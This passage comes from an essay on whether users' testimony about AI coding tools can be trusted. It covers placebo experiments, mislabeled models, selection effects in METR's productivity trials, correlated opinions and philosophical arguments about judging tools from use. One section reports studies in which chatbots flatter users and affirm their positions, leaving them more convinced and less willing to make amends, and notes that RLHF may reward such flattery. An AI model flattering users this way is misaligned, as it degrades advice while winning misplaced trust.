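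The same could happen to someone who spends weekends learning to write prompts, or who spends $600 on Claude in a month, as one Hacker News commenter did. Kunda thought people change their minds this way to avoid concluding that they have been foolish. The research she reviewed found that they do so mainly when they chose freely and could have foreseen the consequences. If so, a freelancer who bought a subscription has more to justify than an employee whose company supplied one.

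But effort can also make people more skilled. Looi (2026) surveyed 147 developers for *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development* and found that those who used AI coding tools more often also reported saving more time (a correlation of 0.46). They might have been justifying their effort, getting better with practice, or using the tools often because the tools helped. A survey can't separate these explanations, but Aronson and Mills could because they randomly chose who took the embarrassing test and played everyone the same recording.

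### Help from an AI that did not exist

People who expect a tool to help them can believe that it did, even when it made no difference. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 40 word puzzles to solve on their own and 40 to solve with an AI that supposedly watched them through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard. The 75 people in the final analysis expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it, but they solved about 24 either way. Afterwards, they still rated their performance as better with the AI.

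In an earlier experiment with different participants, the researchers told one group that wrong answers would lead to easier puzzles. The puzzles never got easier in this way, and the participants could have noticed. Yet they agreed more strongly than a control group that the difficulty had adapted well, averaging 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5.

Even a warning may not stop people from expecting an AI to help them. For *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters that appeared on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They told some that an AI would improve their performance, and others that it was unreliable and had made earlier users worse. There was again no AI, but both groups thought they did better with it, estimating on average 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without. They actually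 got about 180 right with it and 179 without, and they responded seven thousandths of a second faster when they thought it was on. In a follow-up, 90 people all read the warning. Those who had to prove that they understood it no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that an AI was at work. The effect on later ratings is also inconsistent. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students the same ordinary computer mouse three times, and on two of those occasions told them that AI was assisting it. The claim raised the students' expectations from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but had no detectable effect on their speed or accuracy, or on how they later rated the mouse's usability and the effort involved.

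In interviews, though, students described one of the "AI" mice as "smoother" and "faster", and nobody suspected a trick. Most testimonials for AI tools are more like these interviews than the rating scales, because people choose their own words and nobody asks them to describe an ordinary tool for comparison.

The placebo experiments cast doubt on users' impressions of uplift, but not on finished work such as Cloudflare's OAuth library.

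### Real models with false labels

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with working models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, the strongest of which was GPT-5. A web page described the model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Participants then worked with it on an image, a message to a potential employer and some funny acronyms.

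Before starting, people rated the model's intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 if they thought it was stronger than it was, and at 4.8 if they thought it was weaker. Using the model narrowed the gap between the two groups' ratings but didn't close it. The model's description influenced regular chatbot users as easily as anyone else. The quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5, was affected by the model's real ability but not by its description.

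Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how much their opinion of it changed, as did how confident they had come to feel. How well they did on the tasks did not predict the change. Comparing reviews can therefore be misleading, since a weak model may impress users who expected little and a strong one may disappoint users who expected too much.

The paper's title is a little too strong, because users did revise their ratings in the right direction after only three tasks. A few weeks of use might have closed the gap, at least on tasks where they could see whether the model had succeeded. This is harder to judge for some tasks, such as writing a funny acronym.

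### Answers that feel personal

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment in which he gave each of his students a personality test and, a week later, a written description of their character. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy 4.3 out of 5. They had all received the same description, which Forer had compiled largely from an astrology book. It included statements that fit almost everyone, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you".

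Bjarnason used this effect to explain the appeal of chatbots in the essay *The LLMentalist Effect* (2023), which compares them with psychics. A psychic makes general statements, and the client supplies the details that make them seem specific. Bjarnason argued that chatbots give generic but plausible answers in the same way, and that the user reads intelligence into them.

This worry is reasonable for career advice, comments on an essay or an analysis of someone's relationship. Users could repeat Forer's test by asking a chatbot to comment on their own essay and on several others, then having a friend remove the names. If they can't pick out the comments on their own essay, the comments were less personal than they seemed. But the effect doesn't explain why a program runs, since a computer doesn't fill in missing details as a reader does. In 2023, the comparison with psychics was already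 a weak explanation of why people think AI tools work for programming, and it is weaker now.

### Assistants that flatter

Praise from an assistant can also lead users to rate it more highly. In 1997 B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that commented on their performance. They told some players repeatedly that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that these players still rated both themselves and the computer more highly than players who received neutral comments did.

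Modern chatbots are much better at flattery. In a study released in 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. This gap doesn't measure error, because the people may sometimes have been too harsh. The researchers also ran experiments, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Requarth notes that participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

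Flattery is a serious problem for the argument from use when the task is advice, because it can make users more satisfied while making the advice worse. Someone who says that a chatbot helped them think through a quarrel with their sister may be describing a conversation that made the quarrel worse. Their satisfaction can therefore be misleading evidence of good advice, rather than just weak evidence. Training on people's ratings, as in RLHF, may reward flattery as well as convincing errors.

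Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from such influences. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers showed property agents and students the same house with different asking prices. The price affected both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. A user's sincere statement that they ignore a chatbot's compliments is therefore weak evidence that the compliments don't affect them.

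### What people tell their employers

Some people who praise AI tools at work don't believe what they say. In *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, Hale (2026) reported in November that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them, and that they felt pressure to use it even when it slowed them down. In *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, Cawley (2026) reported in December that bosses were making AI part of staff appraisals. Most ordinary workers did not share the bosses' view that AI had shortened the working day.

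PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket* reported in October 2026 on a survey of 1,000 full-time American employees, carried out with the analytics company Visier. In the survey, 48% admitted overstating how much they used AI or how good they were at it. Someone can exaggerate their use of a tool without exaggerating how much it helps, so the 48% figure does not measure how many workers misreport AI's benefits.

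The trend is also unclear. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in August that a survey by the software company WalkMe found employees had largely stopped faking expertise in AI. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that they had instead acquired confidence they hadn't earned. If he is right, some workers who used to knowingly overstate their expertise now wrongly believe they have it.

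That would make the error harder to correct. An employee who lies to a manager knows the truth and may tell it in an anonymous survey, as the 48% apparently did. But one who has talked themselves into believing that AI helps will give everyone the same answer, and only a measurement could show that they are wrong.

The workplace can also shape people's sincere opinions. In Looi's survey, 59% of the most enthusiastic developers worked under a company policy on AI coding, compared with 5% of the most cautious. Employers may have pressured the enthusiasts or given them better tools and training, or the enthusiasts may have pushed for the policies.

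### Sceptics have motives too

A programmer who takes pride in writing code by hand, or who worries about being replaced, has a reason to want AI tools to fail. So does anyone who has published an essay calling them useless. Such a person might try a tool once, with a careless prompt and an unusually hard problem, and stop when it fails. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that liberals and conservatives were similarly motivated to reject scientific findings that conflicted with their attitudes. Supporters and critics of AI tools may both be prone to the same bias.

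People sometimes abandon a useful tool because they have seen it make mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well business students would do, and let them bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. A sceptic who stops at the first failure behaves the same way, but these participants had no particular reason to dislike the model.

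Low expectations may also reduce satisfaction. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people a choice between a powerful model and a smaller, "eco-friendly" one. Those who chose the smaller model reported lower quality and less satisfaction, which the researchers interpret as a placebo effect. But because participants chose their own model, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Morabito and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it assigned the misleading descriptions at random.

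Readers may penalise work just because AI was involved. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI, but 24% of those who had. Some of this distrust may be sensible, since a report written with AI could contain errors that nobody has checked. But it gives employees a reason to hide their use of AI, while other employers give them a reason to exaggerate it.

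None of these experiments measured professional pride or fear of unemployment, so the claim that these motives distort programmers' tests of AI tools is an inference. People are not always averse to AI, either. Kloft and colleagues tried to make people expect harm from an AI and failed.

### Does a motive show that someone is wrong?

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis complained that people had stopped showing that their opponents were wrong and instead just explained how they had become so silly, a habit he called Bulverism. Both sides of the argument over AI do this when sceptics say that enthusiasts are defending their subscriptions and enthusiasts say that sceptics are defending their jobs. Someone could have either motive and still reach the correct conclusion.

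A person's motive affects how much weight their unsupported word deserves. Suppose an enthusiast would praise a tool 90% of the time if it helped and 60% of the time if it didn't, while a sceptic would praise it 50% of the time if it helped and 10% of the time if it didn't. The enthusiast's praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The sceptic's praise has a ratio of 5. The enthusiast's criticism, however, is stronger evidence than the sceptic's, because it favours the view that the tool doesn't help by 4 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 for the sceptic's.

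So a report that goes against the speaker's wishes, like Varda's on Claude, deserves extra weight. A report that fits the speaker's wishes is still weak evidence for what they say. An enthusiast's praise would count against a tool only if enthusiasts praised tools more often when the tools failed than when they worked. If someone would praise a tool whatever happened, the likelihood ratio is 1 and we can ignore their praise, like the stories of the jester who had to please the king.

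These ratios apply only when listeners have to take someone's word. If a user publishes the program and its tests, other people can run them and get the same result, whatever the user thinks of the tool. OpenAI had a strong motive to claim a proof of a famous theorem, but that is no reason to doubt the proof that Lean checked. OpenAI's motives could still have affected which results it chose to publish.

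## Whose experiences reach the debate?

Even if every user judged an AI tool accurately and described it honestly, the reports that reach other people could still be misleading. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases they want to draw conclusions about. A stranger reads about an experience with the tool only if someone tried it, kept using it, gave it a suitable task and published the result, and others then shared the post. Reports can drop out at any of these stages, and favourable and unfavourable ones may drop out at different rates.

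### Who tries the tool, and who stays

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries and found that 80% used generative AI regularly. The others mostly said they lacked the skill or time, saw no need for it, or thought the tools were not mature enough. Someone who sees no need for AI may be right about their own work, so other people's good results are weak evidence that it would help them. The 80% figure may be too high, because the respondents were not a random sample and people who like AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

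When people try a tool, dislike it and stop using it, their experiences can go uncounted. Imagine that 1,000 people try a tool, and that it helps 400 of them and slows down 600. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second keep using it, 360 and 180 people remain. The tool helped two thirds of these 540 users, but only 40% of everyone who tried it. If it saves each person it helps 20% of their time and adds 10% to everyone else's, the average saving is 10% among those who stayed, five times the 2% average among everyone who tried it.

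The 460 people who left are just as unrepresentative, since the tool slowed down 420 of them, or 91%. A researcher who interviewed only current users would reach the opposite conclusion from one who interviewed only former users, even if everyone answered honestly. They would have to combine their results and know how many people were in each group to recover the 40% figure.

This example assumes that people can tell whether the tool helped them, but the developers in METR's early-2025 trial could not. If people instead stayed because the tool felt fast, and that feeling was unrelated to its real effect, the tool would still have helped only about 40% of the remaining users, but nearly all of them would say that it had.

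### Sceptics who stopped too early

Someone whose first attempts with a tool go badly may give it up even if it would have suited them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so further use corrects a first impression that is too favourable, but one that is too unfavourable goes uncorrected because they stop. Denrell and March concluded that learning from experience is biased against new and risky options, and against anything that looks worse at first than it is.

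Suppose a tool succeeds on 60% of each person's tasks, and everyone starts by trying it on two. About 16% of people will see it fail both times. If they give up, their records will show a success rate of zero. If everyone else does 18 more tasks, their records will average 61%. The people who gave up are honest but badly wrong about the tool, which would have worked as well for them as for anyone. In the example of the 1,000 people, by contrast, most of those who left had good reason to. An outsider who hears "it never worked for me" can't tell whether the tool suited the speaker poorly or the speaker gave up after bad luck.

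In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proved that the bias remains even if people cut back after a bad start rather than stopping. In his illustration, people try an activity with an average payoff of zero twice, then ten more times if their average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. About 59% of them end up with a negative average. If someone's first two results average +1, the ten new results bring that average down to +1/6, on average. If the first two average −1, the single new result brings it up only to −2/3, on average. The bias shrinks as people gather more results.

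People who gather more evidence after a bad start than after a good one have the opposite bias. An enthusiast who stops testing after an early success, but tries a dozen more times after an early failure, will tend to overrate the tool.

People who give up on AI tools also miss any later improvements. Glyph stopped after a few bad attempts, so he could not have learned from his own use whether the tools had become better for his work.

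This doesn't mean everyone should persevere. Denrell and March noted that whatever protects people from rejecting good options too early also makes them more likely to persist with bad ones. If all 1,000 people in the earlier example kept trying, the 40 who left although the tool had helped them would keep using it, but so would 420 people it slowed down.

Other people can supply the missing experience. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise have avoided. An employer who makes everyone use an AI tool for a month could therefore learn from staff who would have stopped using it on the first day, if those staff feel free to say what they think.

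### The tasks that METR did not see

Selection can hide a tool's benefits as well as its failures. METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust the trial's results.

The trial had 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten had taken part in the early-2025 trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. Developers again submitted their own tasks for random assignment.

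| Group | Estimated change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. The change from a 19% slowdown in the first trial to an 18% saving, a difference of 37 percentage points in under a year, may not reflect an improvement in AI's effect. Only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

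When METR (2026) surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but the trial can't measure AI's effect on the ones they hold back. For example, if AI halved the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 20% of the time overall. If the developer held back two of those four, the measured saving would be 12.5%, and if they held back all four, it would be zero.

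Some developers also refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true benefit. That conclusion assumes developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, but those in the first trial were wrong about whether it sped them up at all. However, people can misjudge the average effect and still know which tasks suit the tool best. The developer with the 20-hour task would have to be very wrong for AI not to help with it.

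Lower pay makes the refusals harder to interpret. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial but $50 in the second. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. More people might have agreed to work without AI for $150 an hour, so the increase in refusals does not by itself show how much the tools had improved.

The time measurements were also less reliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 30 minutes it runs. They could record either ten minutes or 40. If the job would have taken 30 minutes by hand, the agent would appear to save 20 minutes in the first case and add ten in the second.

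Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people gave up on the jobs that were slowest by hand, working without AI would look faster than it was. Some also said that their code quality, or how much they tested and documented, depended on whether they used AI, so the recorded times were not always for equivalent work. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

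METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems. Its paper *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either model helped compared with using no AI.

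### Which results people publish

People have more to write about after an afternoon that produces a working program than after one that produces nothing. Spectacular failures, like the agent's five wasted hours in Ludicity's account, also make good stories. People are probably least likely to publish ordinary results, where the tool helped a little or wasted 20 minutes.

In medicine, researchers can measure this filter by comparing what patients choose to publish with trial results. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) does this for the Atkins diet. Among people who reviewed the diet book on Amazon and reported their weight after about six months, 93% had lost at least 10 kg, compared with 27% of participants in a clinical trial. The trial participants should have had an advantage, because they met weekly with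 a dietitian for the first two months.

Fake reviews could explain some of the difference, but de Barra and colleagues expected fakes to appear in bursts, for example after a new edition, and they found a similar exaggeration throughout the 16 years of reviews. The reviewers may also have had more weight to lose, and people who abandoned the diet after a week could not report a result at six months. The difference probably reflects who stayed on the diet as well as who chose to write a review.

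This is a stronger basis than self-delusion for Bjarnason's comparison with folk remedies. A remedy can acquire an undeserved reputation even if every patient describes their own case accurately. But an inflated reputation doesn't show that a treatment is useless. In *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, de Barra found the same pattern for conventional products. Benecol lowers cholesterol, but the average fall among people taking it was 14 milligrams per decilitre in trials and 45 in online reviews. A useful AI tool could get exaggerated reviews in the same way.

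### Which posts spread

Readers then decide which published reports other people see. According to the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), people were claiming that METR's follow-up had found an "18% productivity boost". That claim leaves out the 47 new developers, the interval that includes zero and METR's warning about the data. The post overcorrects a little by saying that METR couldn't complete the experiment, since METR published estimates from more than 800 tasks. Sceptics can quote the first trial just as selectively, by citing the 19% slowdown without mentioning that the trial involved 16 people and tools from early 2025.

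The combined effect of these filters is easiest to calculate with odds. Each filter multiplies the odds that a report is favourable by the share of favourable reports that get through, divided by the share of unfavourable ones that do. Among the 1,000 people who tried the tool, the odds were 400 to 600, or 2 to 3. Those it helped were three times as likely to stay, which makes the odds 2 to 1. If they are also twice as likely to publish, the odds become 4 to 1, and if readers share favourable posts twice as widely, they become 8 to 1. Someone reading about the tool online would then find 89% of the accounts favourable, although it helped only 40% of the people who tried it.

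None of these filters is especially strong or requires anyone to lie. They can also work against each other. On a forum whose members share failures four times as widely as successes, the last step would turn odds of 4 to 1 into even odds. A reader who doesn't know how strong the filters are can't infer the tool's real record from the posts.

### Can so many competent people be wrong?

Tim Bray argued that so many talented programmers were unlikely to be wrong about LLMs. This argument is strong if their errors are independent. When some people guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average of 100 guesses is much more accurate than a single guess, but any errors they share stay in the average.

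To see how much this matters, suppose that *n* people estimate how much time a tool saves. Their errors all have the same variance, *v*, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is then

*v*[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

If the errors were independent, the average of *m* estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the *n* correlated ones:

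*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 reports count as 100/20.8, or about five. Collecting 10,000 would hardly help, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is five here. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the formula to show that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 do little better than one at removing bias. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low".

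The 0.2 is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured the correlation between AI users' errors. But there are good reasons to expect some correlation. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation (2018)* notes that people watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases, which can make them agree more without making them more accurate. Programmers who discuss AI also tend to use the same few models and read the same posts about them.

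The formula overstates the evidence if everyone tends to err in the same direction. The correlation describes how people's errors vary around the average error, and as Arbuzov points out, averaging leaves a bias that everybody has unchanged. If METR had asked a thousand more people with the same average bias as its first developers, its estimate would have been more precise but just as wrong.

Bray's argument was about whether people could all be wrong, not about their average. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers (2026)* gives the odds of this for panels of AI models, and the arithmetic is the same for people. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, they will all be wrong about once in 20 million cases. If the scores that determine their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 cases, and with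 a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

One in 2,000 is still a very small chance, so correlation alone doesn't refute Bray's argument. The assumption that each person is right 70% of the time is weaker, because that figure may be far too high for judgements about time saved. Bray's programmers also weren't a panel chosen in advance. If the people who talk about LLMs are the ones who benefit from them, 14 such people will agree whether the tools help most programmers or only a few.

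The strength of this agreement as evidence also depends on the claim. If 50 programmers each say that a model wrote a program for them that passed their tests, their agreement is very strong evidence that the model can write working programs, because each made a separate check and reading the same blogs doesn't affect whether a program runs. If the same 50 say that the model doubled their speed, their agreement is weaker evidence, because each has compared their work with an imagined alternative, and they may all have misjudged it in the same way.

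Correlated opinions still have some value. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. By this definition, 100 users whose opinions have a correlation of 0.2 are wise, because averaging removes about four fifths of the variance and leaves any shared bias unchanged. But the average can still be badly wrong. A reader who has already heard from 100 enthusiasts on one forum would learn more from a few people with different jobs and attitudes, including some who stopped using the tool, than from 100 more enthusiasts.

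### What popularity and spending add

Giray and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow survey of programmers in which 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. This is more direct evidence of demand than of reliability. People may use a tool that makes frequent mistakes because it is cheap, pleasant to use or good enough for rough drafts, or because their employer requires it.

Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, put worldwide sales of complementary medicines, traditional remedies and home cures at more than $60 billion, despite serious doubts about whether many of them work. They used a mathematical model to explain how ineffective remedies can become popular. In the model, people copy a remedy when they see a sick person using it. People using an ineffective remedy stay ill longer, so others see them using it for longer than they would see someone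 using a remedy that soon cures them. The ineffective remedy can therefore gain more new users, even though more people abandon it.

In the same model, effective remedies usually do better if people keep demonstrating them after they recover, or if the illness keeps coming back. AI tools are closer to these cases, since people who succeed with a tool normally keep using it and have new tasks every week. Popularity is therefore better evidence that a coding assistant works than that a cold cure does. But the model also assumes that people abandon a remedy sooner when it works badly, and users of an AI tool can do that only if they notice its errors.

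Renewing a subscription is stronger evidence than buying one, because the buyer has had time to be disappointed. It is stronger still if the buyer measured the results, but Giray and colleagues found that most teams had no objective measures of productivity or quality. The developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour gave up money, so their choice is more convincing than a survey answer. It shows that they badly wanted to keep using AI, although they may have wanted to avoid tedious work as much as to save time.

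Even when a popular tool makes its users faster, their employers may gain less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to study the tools' effects across 300 million work events. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. With agents, colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and asked for revisions more often. A programmer at one of these firms could truthfully recommend the agent, and the firm could keep paying for it, while reviewers spent more time on its output.

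## Must someone use a tool to judge it?

A reviewer who reads an AI agent's code all day can learn a lot about the agent without running it. Yet enthusiasts often tell critics that they have to try a tool before they can judge it. Some critics instead tell people to avoid the tools, arguing that using them distorts judgement.

### Why people say "you have to try it"

Ptacek later explained, in a comment that Willison reposted, that he meant his essay to disrupt a stalemate of "uninformed arguments about how this stuff works". The complaint has become more common as the tools have changed. In December 2025 the blog Terrible Software argued that AI could write programmers' code but could not do their jobs. Its author expected readers to call the second claim naive, but engineers objected to the first, and some called AI's code trash. The blog's reply, *The Strange Case of Engineers Who Dismiss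 AI* (2025), parodies an engineer who tested ChatGPT once in 2022 and never looked again. It tells readers that their opinion is outdated if they last seriously tried AI more than six months ago.

This is fair to say to someone who describes today's tools from memories of old ones. But the author was guessing that the critics had done so, since none of the comments in the essay gives a date or names a tool.

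Another reason to try a tool is that some of the skill of working with AI seems to be tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, Avdi Grimm compares the dispute over coding agents with an older one about extreme programming, a set of methods that includes writing tests before code and programming in pairs. Other programmers would confidently say that nobody really worked this way, while Grimm did so every day.

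Grimm was reluctant to use coding agents and still objects to much of the AI business. He tried leaving most of the work to the agent and decided that this was good only for small prototypes. He now reviews the agent's work closely and uses tests and automatic checks to block bad code, and he says the results include some of the best code he has delivered. Someone who had tried only the first method could have accurately reported that it produced poor code. Grimm also repeats a colleague's suggestion that some organisations make it impossible to succeed with agents, so their failures and his success could both be real. He and the colleague are building a course on coding agents, which gives him an interest in the answer. But people who have never looked at work done with agents have little basis for saying that nobody benefits from it.

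### Mill's competent judges

The classic argument for letting experienced people decide is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, which opponents called a doctrine fit for pigs. He replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Of two pleasures, the better is the one that almost everyone who has known both clearly prefers, apart from any feeling that they ought to prefer it. Mill thought a pig might disagree with Socrates only because it knows just one side of the question. If the experienced judges disagree among themselves, the majority decides.

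Many programmers who now use AI spent years working without it, so they have experienced both ways of working, unlike someone who refuses to try it. If nearly all of them would rather keep it, Mill's test implies that working with AI is more agreeable.

But Mill made his judges' verdict final only on what is most worth having "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences", and reliability and uplift are consequences. He also thought that only these judges could settle the matter, because there is no other way to compare two pleasures. Working times, however, can be measured, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged which way of working was faster even though they had tried both.

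Mill thought people could also stop being competent judges. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies if nobody feeds it. A programmer's skill may fade in a similar way. Suppose a job used to take someone 60 minutes by hand. After a year of relying on AI, it takes them 60 minutes with the tool and 80 without it. They can truthfully say the tool saves them 20 minutes, but they are no faster than before they started using it.

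Mill used this idea to explain why some people who have known the higher pleasures settle for the lower ones. He believed they had already lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones. Mill can therefore disqualify the judges who dissent, which makes it hard for any vote to go against the higher pleasures. AI enthusiasts do the same if they say that anyone who tried AI and gave up never learned to use it. In both cases, we should ask for evidence that the judge is incompetent, besides the verdict itself.

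### Can converts advise everyone else?

Using a tool may also change what people want. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula invites someone to become a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, and one of them, an old friend, says that only vampires can understand its value. Their testimony is first-hand, but becoming vampires may have changed what they care about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes people's core preferences and they can't know what it is like until they have it. Having a first child can be an example.

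Most new experiences matter much less. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another of Paul's examples, in which nobody can learn what durian tastes like from being told that it smells like dead rats. But anyone curious can take a bite, and they lose very little if they dislike it. Spending an afternoon with a chatbot is much more like trying durian than becoming a vampire.

A year of daily use may be different, because it may change what the user values. Grimm was best known for writing about the pleasures of fine-grained coding, and he describes a "grieving process" as he adjusted to agents. A programmer who loved writing code might come to care more about finishing projects. Their satisfaction would be genuine, but weak evidence that someone who still loves writing code should do the same.

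Glyph judged what working with a coding agent would be like without having worked that way himself. He read the record of how Claude wrote Cloudflare's OAuth library and asked himself whether he would want to work that way, assuming for the sake of argument that the tool was ethical and efficient. The thought nauseated him. He loves reviewing other programmers' code because they learn from his comments, but he expected an agent to keep repeating its mistakes.

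The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes objections to Paul that support Glyph. Some philosophers argue that people can predict a new experience from similar ones, as a babysitter knows something about being a parent. Glyph similarly knows a lot about code review. However, Nomy Arpaly notes that people often overestimate their imagination and so reject testimony that would have corrected them. An afternoon with an agent would be a better test of whether Glyph would hate it than his prediction. But even if he correctly predicted whether he would enjoy the tool, that would not show whether it was reliable.

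Good statistics about other users may not apply to a newcomer either. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half the people who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural do. Someone who might decline one doesn't know that their chance of finding the experience miraculous is 50%.

The benefits of AI seem to vary in a similar way. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI on the task, so they may have had some knowledge of where it helps. But the data have the selection problems that METR described, and the highest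 individual figure may be partly due to luck.

### Judging a practice from outside

Nobody has to take a drug to read the results of its trial, and a doctor who took it would learn little about how well it works for most patients.

Knowing the work can also help someone judge a tool they don't use. James Bennett's *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026) applies an argument by Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects. Brooks suggested that only about a sixth of the time on a software task goes into writing code. If so, a tool that cut coding time to zero would still leave five sixths of the work, and programmers could get at most 20% more done. This limit holds only if the tool speeds up nothing except coding. Finding out whether current agents also help with design, testing and review would require looking at how people use them.

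Someone can have the knowledge needed to judge a tool without using it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this knowledge interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice. People can acquire it by talking at length with practitioners, without doing the work themselves. Peer reviewers, managers of technical projects and coaches who never played the sport may rely on it. Collins and Evans argue that it can be as good as a practitioner's understanding for making technical judgements.

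Collins (2016) tested on himself whether someone can understand a field without practising it. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves but couldn't do their calculations. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, he describes how he and a specialist answered the same seven questions. Nine other specialists then read the answers without names. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The test excluded mathematics, but it supports the idea that a critic could understand AI coding well without doing it.

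The standard is high, though. *Experiments with interactional expertise* found that only people who were well immersed in a group's language could pass as its practising members in conversation. In a second test of Collins, in 2015, four specialists marked anonymous answers out of 32. Other specialists averaged 27 and Collins got 25. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. The best of the astronomers had relied on seminars, committee papers and popular articles. Social scientists with no special knowledge also marked the answers, and they gave all the groups similar scores. Most readers may be equally unable to tell a well-informed critic of AI from a badly informed one.

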